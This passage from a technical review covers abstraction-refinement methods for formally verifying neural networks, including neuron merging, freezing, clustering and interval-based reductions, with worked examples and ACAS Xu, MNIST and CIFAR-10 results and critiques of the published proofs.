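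An UNSAT answer from the loop therefore depends on the merging code as well as the verifier. Marabou's certificate for the merged network doesn't prove that the merged network bounds the original. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) adds a separate proof of this bound, using a different way of merging neurons.

### Choosing what to merge and what to split

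The simplest starting point is to merge every neuron that can be merged, which Elboher and colleagues call abstraction to saturation. This leaves at most four neurons in each hidden layer, one for each class, so an ACAS Xu network shrinks from 300 hidden neurons to at most 24, or at most 70 if the first hidden layer has to stay unmerged.

Their alternative, indicator-guided abstraction, stops earlier. It picks a set of sample inputs that satisfy P, checks after every merge whether the property still holds at all of them, and stops merging as soon as it doesn't. As written, however, the algorithm keeps the merge that caused the failure. Unless it has run out of neurons to merge, the resulting network therefore violates the property at a known input, and the verifier's first answer will be a counterexample.

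To choose which pair to merge next, indicator-guided abstraction finds the largest difference between corresponding incoming weights in each eligible pair, then merges the pair for which this difference is smallest. Suppose three neurons have incoming weights (1, −2), (4, −1) and (2, −3). The largest difference is 3 for the first and second neurons, 2 for the second and third, and 1 for the first and third. The tool would therefore merge the first and third, since taking the larger of each two corresponding weights changes them least.

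When the loop finds a spurious counterexample, the tool splits one neuron off from its group. To choose the neuron, it takes each incoming connection of each original neuron and multiplies how much merging changed the connection's weight by how far the merged neuron's value is from the original neuron's value at the counterexample. It picks the neuron with the highest product.

Suppose all three neurons above have merged into one with weights (4, −1), and the spurious counterexample is (1, 0). On this input, the original neurons have values 1, 4 and 2, and the merged neuron has value 4. The first neuron's highest product is 3 × 3 = 9, the second's is 0, and the third's is 2 × 2 = 4. The tool therefore splits off the first neuron and leaves the other two merged.

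Neither rule uses outgoing weights, although a large outgoing weight magnifies the error that a merge introduces. A poor choice can slow verification but can't make a proof wrong, because every network in the loop is still an upper bound on the original.

### The ACAS Xu experiments

Elboher and colleagues ran the verifier Marabou with and without abstraction, limiting each query to 20 hours. They first compared the two starting points and were surprised that saturation was almost always faster, since it usually needs more rounds of refinement. They suggest this is because Marabou can quickly answer queries about very coarse networks. In the saturation runs that finished, the final network averaged 268.8 neurons, compared with 310 in the original, counting inputs and outputs.

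They then used saturation for the main comparison. One set of 90 queries checked two properties on each of the 45 networks. The other set had 900 robustness queries, 20 for each network, that allowed each input to change by at most δ = 0.1.

| | Marabou alone | With abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| 90 property queries: solved | 35 | 58 |
| Median time, where both finished | 63,671 s | 1,045 s |
| Mean size of final network | 310 | 385 |
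| 900 robustness queries: solved | 893 | 805 |
| Median time, where both finished | 15.07 s | 0.026 s |
| Mean size of final network | 310 | 104.4 |

Abstraction solved 23 more of the property queries and cut the median time from almost 18 hours to about 17 minutes. Yet the final networks were larger on average than the originals. Elboher and colleagues suggest that they were still easier to verify because many of the original neurons remained merged. A network of 385 neurons is also less than a third of the size that the initial splitting can produce. As in the pruning experiments, the number of neurons was a poor predictor of how hard a network was to verify.

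The robustness results are more mixed. Abstraction was hundreds of times faster on a typical query, but it left 95 queries unsolved after 20 hours, compared with seven for Marabou alone. The proof is almost immediate when a coarse network is enough, but refinement can otherwise take longer than verifying the original network directly. The median doesn't capture these failures because most queries were easy. The reported times also exclude the time spent merging neurons, which hardly matters for a query that takes 17 minutes but could matter a great deal for one that takes 0.026 seconds.

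The robustness queries were also easier than a full check of local robustness. Elboher and colleagues chose inputs where the winning advice had a much lower score than the runner-up, and asked only whether the runner-up could overtake it. When the margin is wide, a merged network can overestimate the original network's output somewhat without crossing the threshold.

Later tests of the same tool were less favourable. Liu, Xing and colleagues ran it on 900 ACAS Xu robustness queries at each of four values of δ, with a one-hour limit. Starting from saturation, it solved 884 queries at δ = 0.01 but only 233 at δ = 0.04. Where it succeeded, the final networks averaged between 684 and 828 hidden neurons, more than twice as many as the originals. Liu, Xing and colleagues blame the initial fourfold growth. Their queries also required the advice to stay the same, rather than comparing it only with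 a distant runner-up, which probably explains some of the difference from the earlier figure of 104.4.

Their tests also reversed the ranking of the two starting points. Indicator-guided abstraction was faster on average than saturation and solved more queries at every δ (327 compared with 233 at δ = 0.04), so saturation isn't a safe default even for ACAS Xu.

Even reruns by overlapping groups of researchers disagree. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (Elboher, Cohen and Katz, 2022) reports a rerun with a two-hour limit, in which the tool timed out on 116 of 900 robustness queries. The original run had 95 timeouts, so its extra 18 hours apparently added little. Cohen and colleagues also used a two-hour limit, the same type of processor and 20 robustness properties per network, but recorded 501 timeouts and 397 finished queries. Different settings for the initial abstraction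 could explain some of this gap, but neither paper discusses it. The tool's success rate on ACAS Xu is therefore uncertain, though every proof it finishes is valid if the merging is sound.

All the original experiments used networks with 300 hidden neurons and five inputs. Cohen and colleagues later tried the tool on three MNIST networks with 144 to 320 hidden neurons, allowing three days per query. On the largest network, the tool finished 230 queries and timed out on 716.

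## What happens when the merged network is too coarse?

Merging fails on harder queries because its errors build up from layer to layer. A merged neuron's value is too high or too low, its outgoing weights multiply that error, and the next layer adds more. In the network 3·ReLU(10x) + 4·ReLU(x), a single merge doubled the output. When six layers are merged to saturation, the upper bound can be so far above the true output that almost any input looks like a violation.

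Refinement then lowers the bound slowly. A saturated ACAS Xu network has at most 24 hidden neurons, which stand for as many as 1,200 copies. If each round splits off one neuron, the loop could need 1,176 refinements, and the verifier must run again after each. The later runs may also involve networks larger than the original. Four papers from 2022 propose ways to reduce this work. Three improve the merging loop, and the fourth uses a different kind of abstraction for convolutional networks.

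### Freezing a neuron at its limit

NARv, the tool of Liu, Xing and colleagues, starts from the two-class version of the network. It has a second way to shrink the network, called Freeze, which replaces an inc neuron with a constant equal to its upper limit and a dec neuron with a constant equal to its lower limit. NARv then adds the constant's effect to the next layer's biases and deletes the neuron.

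Take the earlier example with x₁ and x₂ in [0, 1]:

a = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), b = ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂), y = a + 2b.

Since a never exceeds 1, freezing it gives

y′ = 1 + 2·ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂).

This is never below y, and its maximum is 5, the same as the original's, so freezing can prove y ≤ 5.5. Merging a and b also left one neuron, but it raised the maximum to 6 and produced a spurious counterexample.

Ordinary pruning would replace a with zero, leaving 2b, which never exceeds 4. A verifier could then prove y ≤ 4.5 for the pruned network even though the original reaches 5. Deleting a dec neuron is safe, however. Its ReLU output is never negative, so replacing it with zero can only raise the network's output or leave it unchanged.

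The limits used for freezing hold only for inputs that satisfy P, so a frozen network, unlike a merged one, can't be reused for a different input region. But freezing becomes more accurate as the region shrinks. It also works in the first hidden layer when inputs can be negative, because the limits account for them.

### How NARv chooses between merging and freezing

NARv estimates each neuron's typical value as the midpoint of its range and starts with the neuron that has the lowest midpoint. It then estimates how much accuracy each available step would lose. For freezing a neuron, the estimated loss is the distance between the constant and the neuron's midpoint. For merging two neurons, NARv divides the total change in each neuron's incoming weights by the total size of those weights, multiplies the result by that neuron's midpoint, and adds the two products.

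In the example, neuron a ranges from 0 to 1 and neuron b from 0 to 2, so NARv starts with a. Freezing a gives a loss of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Merging a and b changes a's weights from (1, −2) to (2, −2), a change of 1 out of 3, and b's from (2, −3) to (2, −2), a change of 1 out of 5. Merging therefore gives a loss of ⅓·0.5 + ⅕·1 ≈ 0.37, which is lower, so NARv would merge the two neurons.

Merging is better on average, since it raises the output by about 0.47 over the whole square of inputs, while freezing raises it by about 0.92. But a proof depends on the maximum, where freezing adds nothing and merging adds 1. The loss estimate can therefore favour the step that is less useful for the proof.

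NARv needs to compute the neurons' limits only once, on the original network. Any mixture of merges and freezes gives the same network as doing all the freezes first, from the last layer backwards, and then the merges. Freezing a neuron doesn't affect earlier layers, so their limits remain valid.

When the verifier returns a spurious counterexample, NARv scores each step it could undo. The score, which Liu, Xing and colleagues call profit, measures how far the merged or frozen value is from the original neurons' values at the counterexample. NARv undoes the step with the highest profit and repeats this until the counterexample no longer violates the property. It calls the verifier again only after that, which avoids many slow calls. A dependency graph tracks which steps NARv can safely undo at each point.

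### What NARv gained

Liu, Xing and colleagues tested NARv with two complete verifiers, Marabou and Planet. They used an MNIST network with 512 hidden neurons and a CIFAR-10 network with 600, and allowed ten hours per query. These are the numbers of queries solved at some of the disturbance sizes δ they tried:

| Network and δ | Queries | Marabou alone | NARv with Marabou | Planet alone | NARv with Planet |
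|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.02 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| MNIST, 0.05 | 25 | 7 | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.001 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 1 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.003 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 3 |

The benefit was largest on hard queries. On MNIST, abstraction raised Marabou's average time from 60 seconds to 100 at δ = 0.02, but cut it from 7,085 seconds to 972 at δ = 0.03.

On CIFAR-10 at δ = 0.003, NARv with Marabou solved seven of twelve queries and timed out after ten hours on the other five. If the reported average counts each timeout as ten hours, the solved queries took an average of only about seven minutes.

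On the MNIST queries at δ = 0.05, switching to a better-suited verifier helped more than adding abstraction to a poorly suited one. Planet without abstraction solved every query in an average of 1,276 seconds, while NARv with Marabou averaged 8,057 seconds and left five unsolved.

With Marabou as the verifier and a one-hour limit, NARv solved 886 of 900 ACAS Xu queries at δ = 0.04, compared with 327 for the better of the two starting points of CEGAR-NN, the original merging tool. At δ = 0.01, CEGAR-NN solved slightly more, 892 compared with 888. NARv's final networks averaged between 210 and 271 hidden neurons, so even successful abstractions were only 10% to 30% smaller than the original. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from freezing, because NARv also starts with fewer copies and chooses steps by different rules.

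### Reusing what the verifier has learned

After each refinement, CEGAR-NN restarts the verifier from scratch, although the new network is almost identical to the last one. Elboher, Cohen and Katz's method, residual reasoning, instead carries over information about branches the verifier has already ruled out.

Suppose a merged inc neuron m stands for v₁ and v₂. While checking the merged network, the verifier shows that no violation is possible with m active. It then finds a spurious counterexample with m inactive, and the tool splits m back into v₁ and v₂. The verifier can now rule out every case where both v₁ and v₂ are active. Once it assumes v₁ is active, it can set v₂ to inactive without exploring the alternative.

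To see why, suppose some input violates the property on the refined network with v₁ and v₂ both active. The weighted sum of m is at least as large as that of v₁ or v₂, so m is active on the same input. The merged network's output is at least as high as the refined network's, so this input would violate the property there too. But the verifier has already shown that no input violates the property on the merged network with m active.

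This argument supports a stronger rule. If v₁ alone is active, m must be active too, so when m is inactive, the verifier could set both v₁ and v₂ to inactive. Elboher, Cohen and Katz use a weaker rule, which excludes only the case where both are active.

A verifier usually rules out a branch only after assuming the states of several other neurons, which limits when it can reuse that information. The searches must make the same assumptions about all earlier neurons and the other neurons in the same layer, and corresponding assumptions about m and its two parts. The verifier must also have set every inc neuron in later layers to active and every dec neuron there to inactive.

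The last condition is necessary because refinement lowers the values of later inc neurons. If such a neuron couldn't be active in the merged network, it can't be active in the refined one either. But a neuron that couldn't be inactive before refinement may become inactive afterwards, so ruling out the inactive case would be unsafe. Dec neurons behave in the opposite way. The condition is easiest to meet for merges in the last hidden layer, because no hidden neurons come after it.

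Elboher, Cohen and Katz added residual reasoning to Marabou and compared it with CEGAR-NN on 1,080 ACAS Xu queries, with a two-hour limit. Timeouts fell from 125 to 102. Residual reasoning was faster on 188 queries and slower on 119, counting differences of up to five seconds as ties. It explored 21.5% fewer search states on average, but the extra bookkeeping took 82 of the 885 seconds in an average run. Residual reasoning also requires changes inside the verifier, whereas CEGAR-NN and NARv can use an existing verifier unchanged.

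### Does a higher threshold rule out spurious counterexamples?

Cohen and colleagues keep the merged network but change the property. If the merged network's output is always at least d above the original's, then the original's output is at most c whenever the merged output is at most c + d. The verifier can therefore check the merged network against the higher threshold c + d, which should produce fewer spurious counterexamples.

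CEGARETTE-NN computes a lower limit l on the merged network's output and an upper limit u on the original's. It sets d to l − u, or to zero if that is negative. In the paper's example, the merged network 7·ReLU(10x) has outputs between 1,400 and 1,470 for x in [20, 21], while the original never exceeds 714, so d = 1,400 − 714 = 686. To prove that the original stays below 800, the verifier can check that the merged network stays below 800 + 686 = 1,486. Its maximum is 1,470, so the proof succeeds without refinement.

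However, a raised threshold can lead to a proof only when the property has already been proved. The merged output is at least l for every allowed input, so it can stay at or below c + l − u only if l ≤ c + l − u, which means that u ≤ c. Since u is an upper limit on the original network's output, u ≤ c proves the property without the merged network. In the example, calculating u had already shown that the original network's output never exceeds 714.

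If u is greater than c and d is positive, every allowed input violates the property on the merged network, whichever threshold the verifier uses. The tool then has to refine the network as before.

Cohen and colleagues nevertheless reported a large improvement. Within two hours, CEGARETTE-NN finished 851 ACAS Xu queries, compared with 397 for CEGAR-NN. On three MNIST networks with a three-day limit, it finished 1,823 queries in total, compared with 1,221. On the deepest of the three, which has 15 hidden layers, it finished fewer queries than CEGAR-NN, 529 compared with 595.

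The gain seems to have come from the bounding method. With plain interval arithmetic, CEGARETTE-NN finished 397 ACAS Xu queries, the same number as CEGAR-NN. It finished 833 with DeepPoly, a bound-propagation method, and 851 with symbolic bound tightening, which tracks linear formulas so that matching terms can cancel. These two methods could probably have settled many of the extra queries on the original network by themselves. Comparing CEGARETTE-NN with each method alone would test this, but Cohen and colleagues used only CEGAR-NN as a baseline.

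Their MNIST counts should also be read with some caution, because the results cover 664, 946 and 696 queries for the three networks, while the experiment's description gives 653, 797 and 560.

### Why the three results can't be ranked

NARv, residual reasoning and CEGARETTE-NN all have results for 900 or nearly 900 ACAS Xu robustness queries, with Marabou doing the verification. Even so, their scores are not comparable:

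| Method | Time limit | Finished by CEGAR-NN | Finished by the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| NARv, δ = 0.04 | 1 hour | 233 or 327 | 886 |
| Residual reasoning | 2 hours | 784 | 805 |
| CEGARETTE-NN | 2 hours | 397 | 851 |

CEGAR-NN's own score ranges from 233 to 784, so differences in the queries or settings had a larger effect than most of the improvements. Residual reasoning also had the least room to improve because its baseline already finished 87% of the queries.

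These comparisons also don't show that abstraction is worthwhile on ACAS Xu, because none of them includes Marabou alone. In the original 2019 experiment, Marabou alone finished 893 of 900 robustness queries, although it had 20 hours for each. The best evidence of a benefit is for NARv, which solved hard queries on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks that the same verifier couldn't solve alone.

### Cutting connections in convolutional networks

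In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz (2022) remove connections instead of merging neurons. A convolutional neuron takes input from only a small patch of the previous layer, and many neurons share weights. Verifiers usually convert a convolutional layer into an ordinary one, which loses this compact form and can make the query much larger.

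The tool CNN-Abs computes a range for every neuron in the last convolutional or max-pooling layer before the fully connected part of the network. (A max-pooling neuron outputs the largest value in a small group.) It then cuts the layer's incoming connections and lets each neuron take any value in its range. The hidden layers before the cut no longer affect the output, so the tool can delete them.

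This produces an over-approximation because the free neurons can take every combination of values that a real input can produce, plus some that no real input can. The extra combinations are why interval arithmetic gave an impossible output of 4 in the earlier two-neuron example.

CNN-Abs doesn't need to sort neurons into inc and dec, since the ranges cover errors in both directions. If the verifier finds a spurious counterexample, CNN-Abs reconnects some of the neurons. Reconnecting a neuron also restores the patch of the previous layer that feeds into it and everything that patch depends on. The restored area widens toward the input, but in a convolutional network it often covers only part of each layer. In a fully connected network, reconnecting one neuron would restore almost everything before it, so the method would save very little computation.

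Ostrovsky and colleagues compared five rules for choosing which neurons to reconnect, along with a random order. The choice made little difference. They selected a rule that favours neurons with high average values on test images of the same class. A spurious counterexample triggers refinement, but none of the five rules uses it to choose the neurons.

The CNN-Abs evaluation covered three MNIST networks with between 2,719 and 4,636 neurons after conversion. The 900 queries used ε between 0.01 and 0.03 and tested only whether the runner-up class could win. With Marabou as the verifier and a one-hour limit, CNN-Abs solved 13% more queries than Marabou alone. On queries both solved, it reduced the average time by 15.7%. Some of the gain may come from a tighter bound for max-pooling introduced in the same paper.

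The improvement was mainly in proofs. CNN-Abs proved 61 properties on which Marabou alone timed out, and it usually needed only a small abstract network to do so. When a property was false, CNN-Abs often had to restore the whole network before finding a real counterexample. One reason is that in the first round, no pixel affects the abstract network's output. The verifier can return values for the free neurons that violate the property, but the accompanying image is arbitrary, so it is unlikely to violate the property in the original network.

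CNN-Abs can't be compared directly with the merging tools. Cohen and colleagues also used MNIST and Marabou, but their networks were fully connected with at most 320 hidden neurons, and their experiments had a time limit of three days.

### Refining the bounds instead of the network

The 2025 paper *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* uses a method that merges neurons with similar bounds and adds intervals to the next layer's biases to cover the error from merging. The merged network therefore outputs a set that contains the original network's output, rather than a single value above it as in earlier work.

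*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) leaves the network at full size and uses spurious counterexamples to guide branch and bound. When a bound is too loose for a proof, the method finds the input where the bound is worst. The bound is a linear function of the input, so this input is at a corner of the allowed region, determined by the signs of the coefficients.

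If the original network satisfies the property at that point, the method measures how far each unstable neuron's upper line is above the true ReLU there. It multiplies each gap by that neuron's effect on the bound and splits the neuron with the largest product. It ignores errors from the lower lines because α,β-CROWN can already reduce those by adjusting their slopes.

Suppose two neurons affect the bound equally, and their weighted sums range from −2 to 18 and from −4 to 4. A rule that splits the neuron with the wider range would choose the first. But if the counterexample gives them weighted sums of 8 and 0, the upper lines are too high by 1 and 2, so splitting the second neuron removes the larger error.

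Li, Song and Li added this rule to α,β-CROWN and compared it with BaBSR, a quick rule that estimates how much each split would improve the bound. They also ran FSB, a slower rule that tries out promising splits before choosing one. The table gives the average number of branches and the average time:

| Network | BaBSR | Counterexample-guided | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, deep | 1,699; 9.8 s | 8; 7.1 s | 6; 10.3 s |
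| CIFAR-10, wide | 33,533; 25.2 s | 52,884; 30.9 s | 19,768; 19.6 s |
| CIFAR-10, base | 63,474; 40.7 s | 48,757; 29.4 s | 34,936; 26.1 s |
| MNIST | 911; 8.5 s | 996; 9.6 s | 651; 8.4 s |

The new rule was faster than BaBSR on two of the four networks and slower on the other two. On the wide network, it was at least as fast as BaBSR on 93% of queries, but a few very large searches made its average worse. FSB, which tries out the splits directly, needed the fewest branches on all four networks and was faster than the new rule on three, so counterexamples didn't guide the search better than FSB's method.

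## Can neurons be merged by similar behaviour?

The merging rule of Elboher and colleagues depends on the signs of a network's weights, so it can combine neurons with very different values. Merging neurons that produce nearly the same values should change the network much less. *DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) presents a method based on this idea.

### Clustering neurons by their recorded values

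The method runs a set of sample inputs through the network and records each neuron's output for each input. With 1,000 samples, each neuron has a list of 1,000 numbers, and two neurons count as similar if their lists are close. A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, then divides the neurons in a layer into k groups with similar lists.

In each group, the method keeps the neuron closest to the group's average and deletes the rest. This representative keeps its incoming weights, and its outgoing weights become the sums of the whole group's outgoing weights.

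For example, suppose x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and the network is

p = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), q = ReLU(2x₁), y = 3q − 2p.

If the samples are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.4), p outputs 1 and 0.9, while q outputs 1 both times. If the method keeps p, then p's new outgoing weight is 3 − 2 = 1, so the merged network computes y′ = p.

On the first sample, both networks output 1. On the second, the original outputs 3 − 1.8 = 1.2 and the merged network outputs 0.9. The merge replaced q's value of 1 with 0.9, and q's outgoing weight of 3 turned that difference of 0.1 into an error of 0.3.

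Later layers can magnify the error further. Ashok and colleagues show that, on the sampled inputs, the error in the next layer is at most |W·e| + d, where W is the weight matrix, e is the error in the current layer, and d is the distance between each neuron in the next layer and its representative.

The method chooses the number of groups one layer at a time, from input to output. In each layer, it searches for the smallest number that keeps the network's accuracy above a chosen minimum.

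### What a transferred proof needs

Ashok and colleagues verify the merged network with DeepPoly, which computes a range for every neuron. To extend the result to the original network, they widen each representative's range by the radius of its group, which is the largest distance between the representative and any neuron it replaced. They compute the next layer's ranges from these wider ones. If the correct class has the highest score for every value in the final ranges, they conclude that the original network is robust.

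The radius is calculated only from the samples, but the published proof uses it as a limit for the whole region. In the example, the sampled radius is 0.1 and p never exceeds 1.2, so the formula gives y ≤ 1·(1.2 + 0.1) = 1.3. But the original network outputs 1.6 at (0.6, 0.4), where q is 1.2 and p is 1.

Correcting the radius alone doesn't fix this. Over the whole region, p and q differ by up to 0.2, which raises the limit only to 1.4. The formula multiplies the radius by the merged weight, 1, although q's weight to y was 3 before the merge. The published proof doesn't account for this because it treats the positive part of the summed weight as the sum of the positive parts, which is correct only if all of a group's weights to the next neuron have the same sign.

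A sound transfer needs a limit d_q for each deleted neuron q with representative r, such that |q(x) − r(x)| ≤ d_q for every input x in the region. Let E_r be the largest error that r can have because of merges in earlier layers. Each weighted sum in the next layer then changes by at most

Σ |w_q|·(d_q + E_r).

The sum covers every neuron q in the original layer, where w_q is the neuron's original outgoing weight and d_q = 0 for the representatives. ReLU can't increase a difference, so repeating this calculation layer by layer gives a valid limit on the output error. In the example, the error is at most 3·0.2 = 0.6, so y ≤ 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.8, which is correct. A robustness proof transfers if the correct class's score exceeds every other class's score by more than the combined errors of the two scores.

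Finding d_q is easy in the first hidden layer, because the two weighted sums differ by a linear function of the input. In the example, this function is x₂ − x₁, which is at most 0.2 in absolute value. Finding d_q is harder in deeper layers because it requires bounds on the original network's neurons, including those that merging was meant to remove from the analysis.

### How many neurons can be removed?

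Ashok and colleagues first measured how far their method could shrink MNIST networks while losing at most one percentage point of test accuracy:

| Hidden layers | Neurons removed | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 50 | 5.7% | 0.10 |
| 6 × 100 | 13.3% | 0.10 |
| 6 × 200 | 30.2% | 0.10 |
| 6 × 300 | 39.9% | 0.20 |
| 6 × 1,000 | 61.7% | 0.01 |

Wider networks could lose more neurons. When Ashok and colleagues allowed accuracy to fall to about 95%, each of the last three layers shrank to roughly 30 neurons, whether it had started with 50 or 500.

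The merged network can replace the original in use, just as a pruned network can. A proof about the merged network then doesn't have to be transferred to the original, so the problems with the radius don't matter. DeepPoly timed out after an hour on the original network, which had six layers of 1,000 neurons, but took less than 21 minutes on the merged version.

Transferring results to the original allowed much less merging. For this test, Ashok and colleagues used 200 images and the network with six layers of 300 neurons:

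| Neurons removed | Images reported robust | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 197 | 48 min |
| 240 (13.3%) | 195 | 36 min |
| 275 (15.3%) | 190 | 36 min |
| 325 (18.1%) | 63 | 35 min |
| 350 (19.4%) | 0 | 34 min |

With 350 neurons removed, DeepPoly still verified the merged network as robust on 196 images, but none of these results transferred to the original network. The same architecture could lose 40% of its neurons with almost no effect on test accuracy, so preserved accuracy is little evidence that a proof will transfer.

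The best setting cut the running time by a quarter, to 36 minutes. Clustering took 13 seconds and transferring the results took five, so DeepPoly accounted for almost all of that time. DeepPoly doesn't split neurons into cases, so an exponential saving wasn't possible.

Because of the problems with the radius, the 195 transferred results aren't proofs. At least 192 of them are still correct, because DeepPoly proved robustness directly on the original network for all but three of the 200 images.

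### Replacing a neuron with a combination of others

Clustering misses neurons that are closely related but have different values. If one neuron always outputs twice as much as another, their lists of values may be far apart, even though doubling the second neuron's output gives the first's. *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks* (Chau, Křetínský and Mohr, 2023) replaces each deleted neuron with a weighted sum of several others.

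The tool LiNNA keeps some of the neurons in each layer and uses them to approximate the rest. Suppose a deleted neuron is approximately αp + βq, where p and q are kept neurons, and had an outgoing weight w to a neuron in the next layer. LiNNA adds αw to p's weight to that neuron and βw to q's. It computes α and β by least squares, which minimises the total squared error on the recorded values.

By default, LiNNA keeps the neurons whose values vary most across the samples. A greedy search that tests each possible removal was usually slightly more accurate, but on an MNIST network with three layers of 100 neurons it took 47 seconds on average, compared with one second for the default.

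On that network, LiNNA was more accurate than DeepAbstract for every share of neurons removed. Across MNIST networks of different sizes, LiNNA's median running times were two to three seconds, while DeepAbstract's ranged from 187 to 2,420 seconds. In four-layer networks with at least 400 neurons per layer, LiNNA could remove 80% of the neurons without a significant loss of accuracy.

LiNNA can also refine a reduced network by restoring neurons. Chau and colleagues found that removing more neurons than necessary and then restoring those with the largest approximation errors gave better accuracy than reducing the network directly to the same size. LiNNA counts any input that the original and reduced networks classify differently as a counterexample, so refinement makes the networks agree more often but doesn't target a particular safety property.

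Chau and colleagues also prove a limit on the output error:

error ≤ b(a^(L−1) − 1)/(a − 1).

L is the number of layers, a depends on the size of the weights and the replacement coefficients, and b depends on the weights and the largest approximation error. The limit grows quickly with depth when a is greater than 1. With a = 3, b = 0.1 and seven layers, the limit is 36.4, which would usually be far too large for a proof.

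Like the radius in DeepAbstract, the approximation error is calculated only from sampled inputs. Chau and colleagues measured the error on new images after removing 30% of the neurons from an MNIST network. It was usually much smaller than the largest error on the training samples, but for some neurons a test image produced a larger one. The sampled maximum therefore isn't a reliable limit even for ordinary images, and a robustness proof also has to cover images chosen to make the error as large as possible. Chau and colleagues didn't test LiNNA with a verifier.

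### Comparing weights instead of samples

Weights don't depend on the choice of samples, so comparing them can give a guarantee for every input. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) adapts bisimulation, a test computer scientists use to decide whether two processes behave identically. Neurons belong in the same group if they have the same activation function, the same bias and the same total incoming weight from each group in the previous layer.

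For example, suppose two neurons always output the same value v. One neuron in the next layer has weights 1 and 3 from them, and another has weights 2 and 2. Both receive 4v, so if they also have the same bias and no other inputs, they always produce the same value. We can merge each pair into one neuron and connect the two merged neurons with a weight of 4. This doesn't change the network's output for any input.

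Such exact matches are too rare to shrink most networks much, so Prabhakar also defines an approximate version, in which biases and total weights may differ by up to δ. The output error still has a bound, but with ReLU this bound can grow at each layer by a factor of 2 × (number of neurons in the widest layer) × (largest weight). With 100 neurons per layer and a largest weight of 0.5, that factor is 100.

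Chau and colleagues implemented approximate bisimulation and compared it with LiNNA. On networks with at least 400 neurons per layer, bisimulation could remove about 55% of the neurons without a significant loss of accuracy, while LiNNA could remove 80%. Some neurons behave similarly on typical images in ways that can be seen in their recorded values but not in their weights. Using these similarities helps preserve accuracy but doesn't give a guarantee.

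Another option is to measure the difference between the original and reduced networks directly. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (Xiang and Shao, 2022) bounds how far apart two networks' outputs can be on the same input. It does this with reachability analysis, which encloses every output a network can produce. Xiang and Shao used the compressed networks to speed up verification of ACAS Xu. The bound can cover a whole region of inputs, but the analysis has to include the original network.

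### Covering the error with intervals

Merged networks can also account for what a merge changes by using intervals as weights, as in a 2019 method by Prabhakar and Afzal. If two neurons have incoming weights of 2 and 3 from the same input, the merged neuron can have the weight [2, 3], which covers both. According to Ashok and colleagues, this method randomly chooses which neurons to merge and was tested only on ACAS Xu.

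INNAbstract, introduced by Boudardara and colleagues in 2023, extends interval networks to other activation functions, such as tanh. Ladner and Althoff's *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (2023) notes that INNAbstract can reduce an ACAS Xu network to ten neurons, but that the resulting output ranges can have a radius of up to 10¹⁷. These ranges are far too wide to prove the required properties. Ladner and Althoff were presenting a competing method, so their comparison probably doesn't show INNAbstract at its best.

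Their own method, implemented in the MATLAB toolbox CORA, keeps ordinary weights and puts the intervals in the biases. It computes each neuron's range over the input region and groups neurons whose ranges lie within a tolerance δ of a common value. It then multiplies these neurons' ranges by their outgoing weights, adds the results to the next layer's biases and deletes the neurons.

In the earlier example, p and q both range from 0.8 to 1.2, so they fit in one group with the common value 1 and δ = 0.2. Deleting both neurons gives an output between 3·0.8 − 2·1.2 = 0 and 3·1.2 − 2·0.8 = 2. This range contains the original output range of 0.4 to 1.6, so a proof for the reduced network that y never exceeds 2.1 also holds for the original. The original network also satisfies y ≤ 1.7, but CORA can no longer prove this after the deletion, because the intervals don't capture that p and q both depend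 on x₁.

This method is sound for every input in the region because the ranges cover all of them. The deleted neurons don't need to be similar, since CORA uses each neuron's own range to compute the new bias. The tolerance limits how wide those ranges can be. NARv's Freeze step keeps only one limit of each deleted neuron's range. CORA keeps both, so it doesn't need to sort neurons by their effect on the output, and it works with several outputs and with activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh.

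Deleting too many neurons makes the bounds loose. If CORA deleted every neuron in a layer, the next layer would receive only fixed intervals, as in plain interval arithmetic.

### How CORA chooses what to delete

CORA normally tracks a network's possible values with zonotopes, sets that record how neurons vary together. Zonotopes are more precise than separate intervals but take more computation. CORA therefore first estimates the ranges of a layer's neurons with interval arithmetic, deletes the neurons it can merge, and computes the zonotope only for the rest.

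The procedure starts by keeping very few neurons. If the proof fails, it keeps more and tries again. If the proof keeps failing, it eventually uses the original network. Unlike the CEGAR loop, it doesn't need counterexamples to determine when to refine.

For fully connected ReLU networks, CORA normally uses zero as the common value, so it deletes neurons that are always inactive or nearly so. In convolutional networks, it takes the common values from the midpoints of the neurons' ranges. This suits images with large areas of similar colour, where neighbouring neurons often have similar values.

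### What CORA's reductions achieved

On MNIST networks with two, four and six layers of 256 neurons, only 5% to 15% of the neurons remained on average at ε = 0.01. The reduced networks were still precise enough to verify all the tested images.

Ladner and Althoff also varied the tolerance on networks with six layers of 200 neurons. The last column gives the share of images they could verify with the reduced network, relative to the original:

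| Activation | ε | Tolerance δ | Neurons remaining | Images verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 28.8% | 100% |
| ReLU | 0.001 | 0.01 | 28.5% | 100% |
| ReLU | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 56.2% | 100% |
| ReLU | 0.005 | 0.1 | 55.0% | 76% |
| Sigmoid | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 63.8% | 100% |
| Sigmoid | 0.005 | 0.01 | 37.0% | 99% |
| Sigmoid | 0.005 | 0.1 | 23.9% | 69% |

For the ReLU network, the tolerance hardly affected how many neurons remained, because most of the deleted neurons were always inactive. Deleting them introduces no error, but as with any stable neurons, it doesn't reduce the number of cases. CORA still saves time because its zonotopes become smaller. The trade-off is clearer for the sigmoid network, because a sigmoid neuron approaches zero or one without reaching it, so deleting it always introduces some error.

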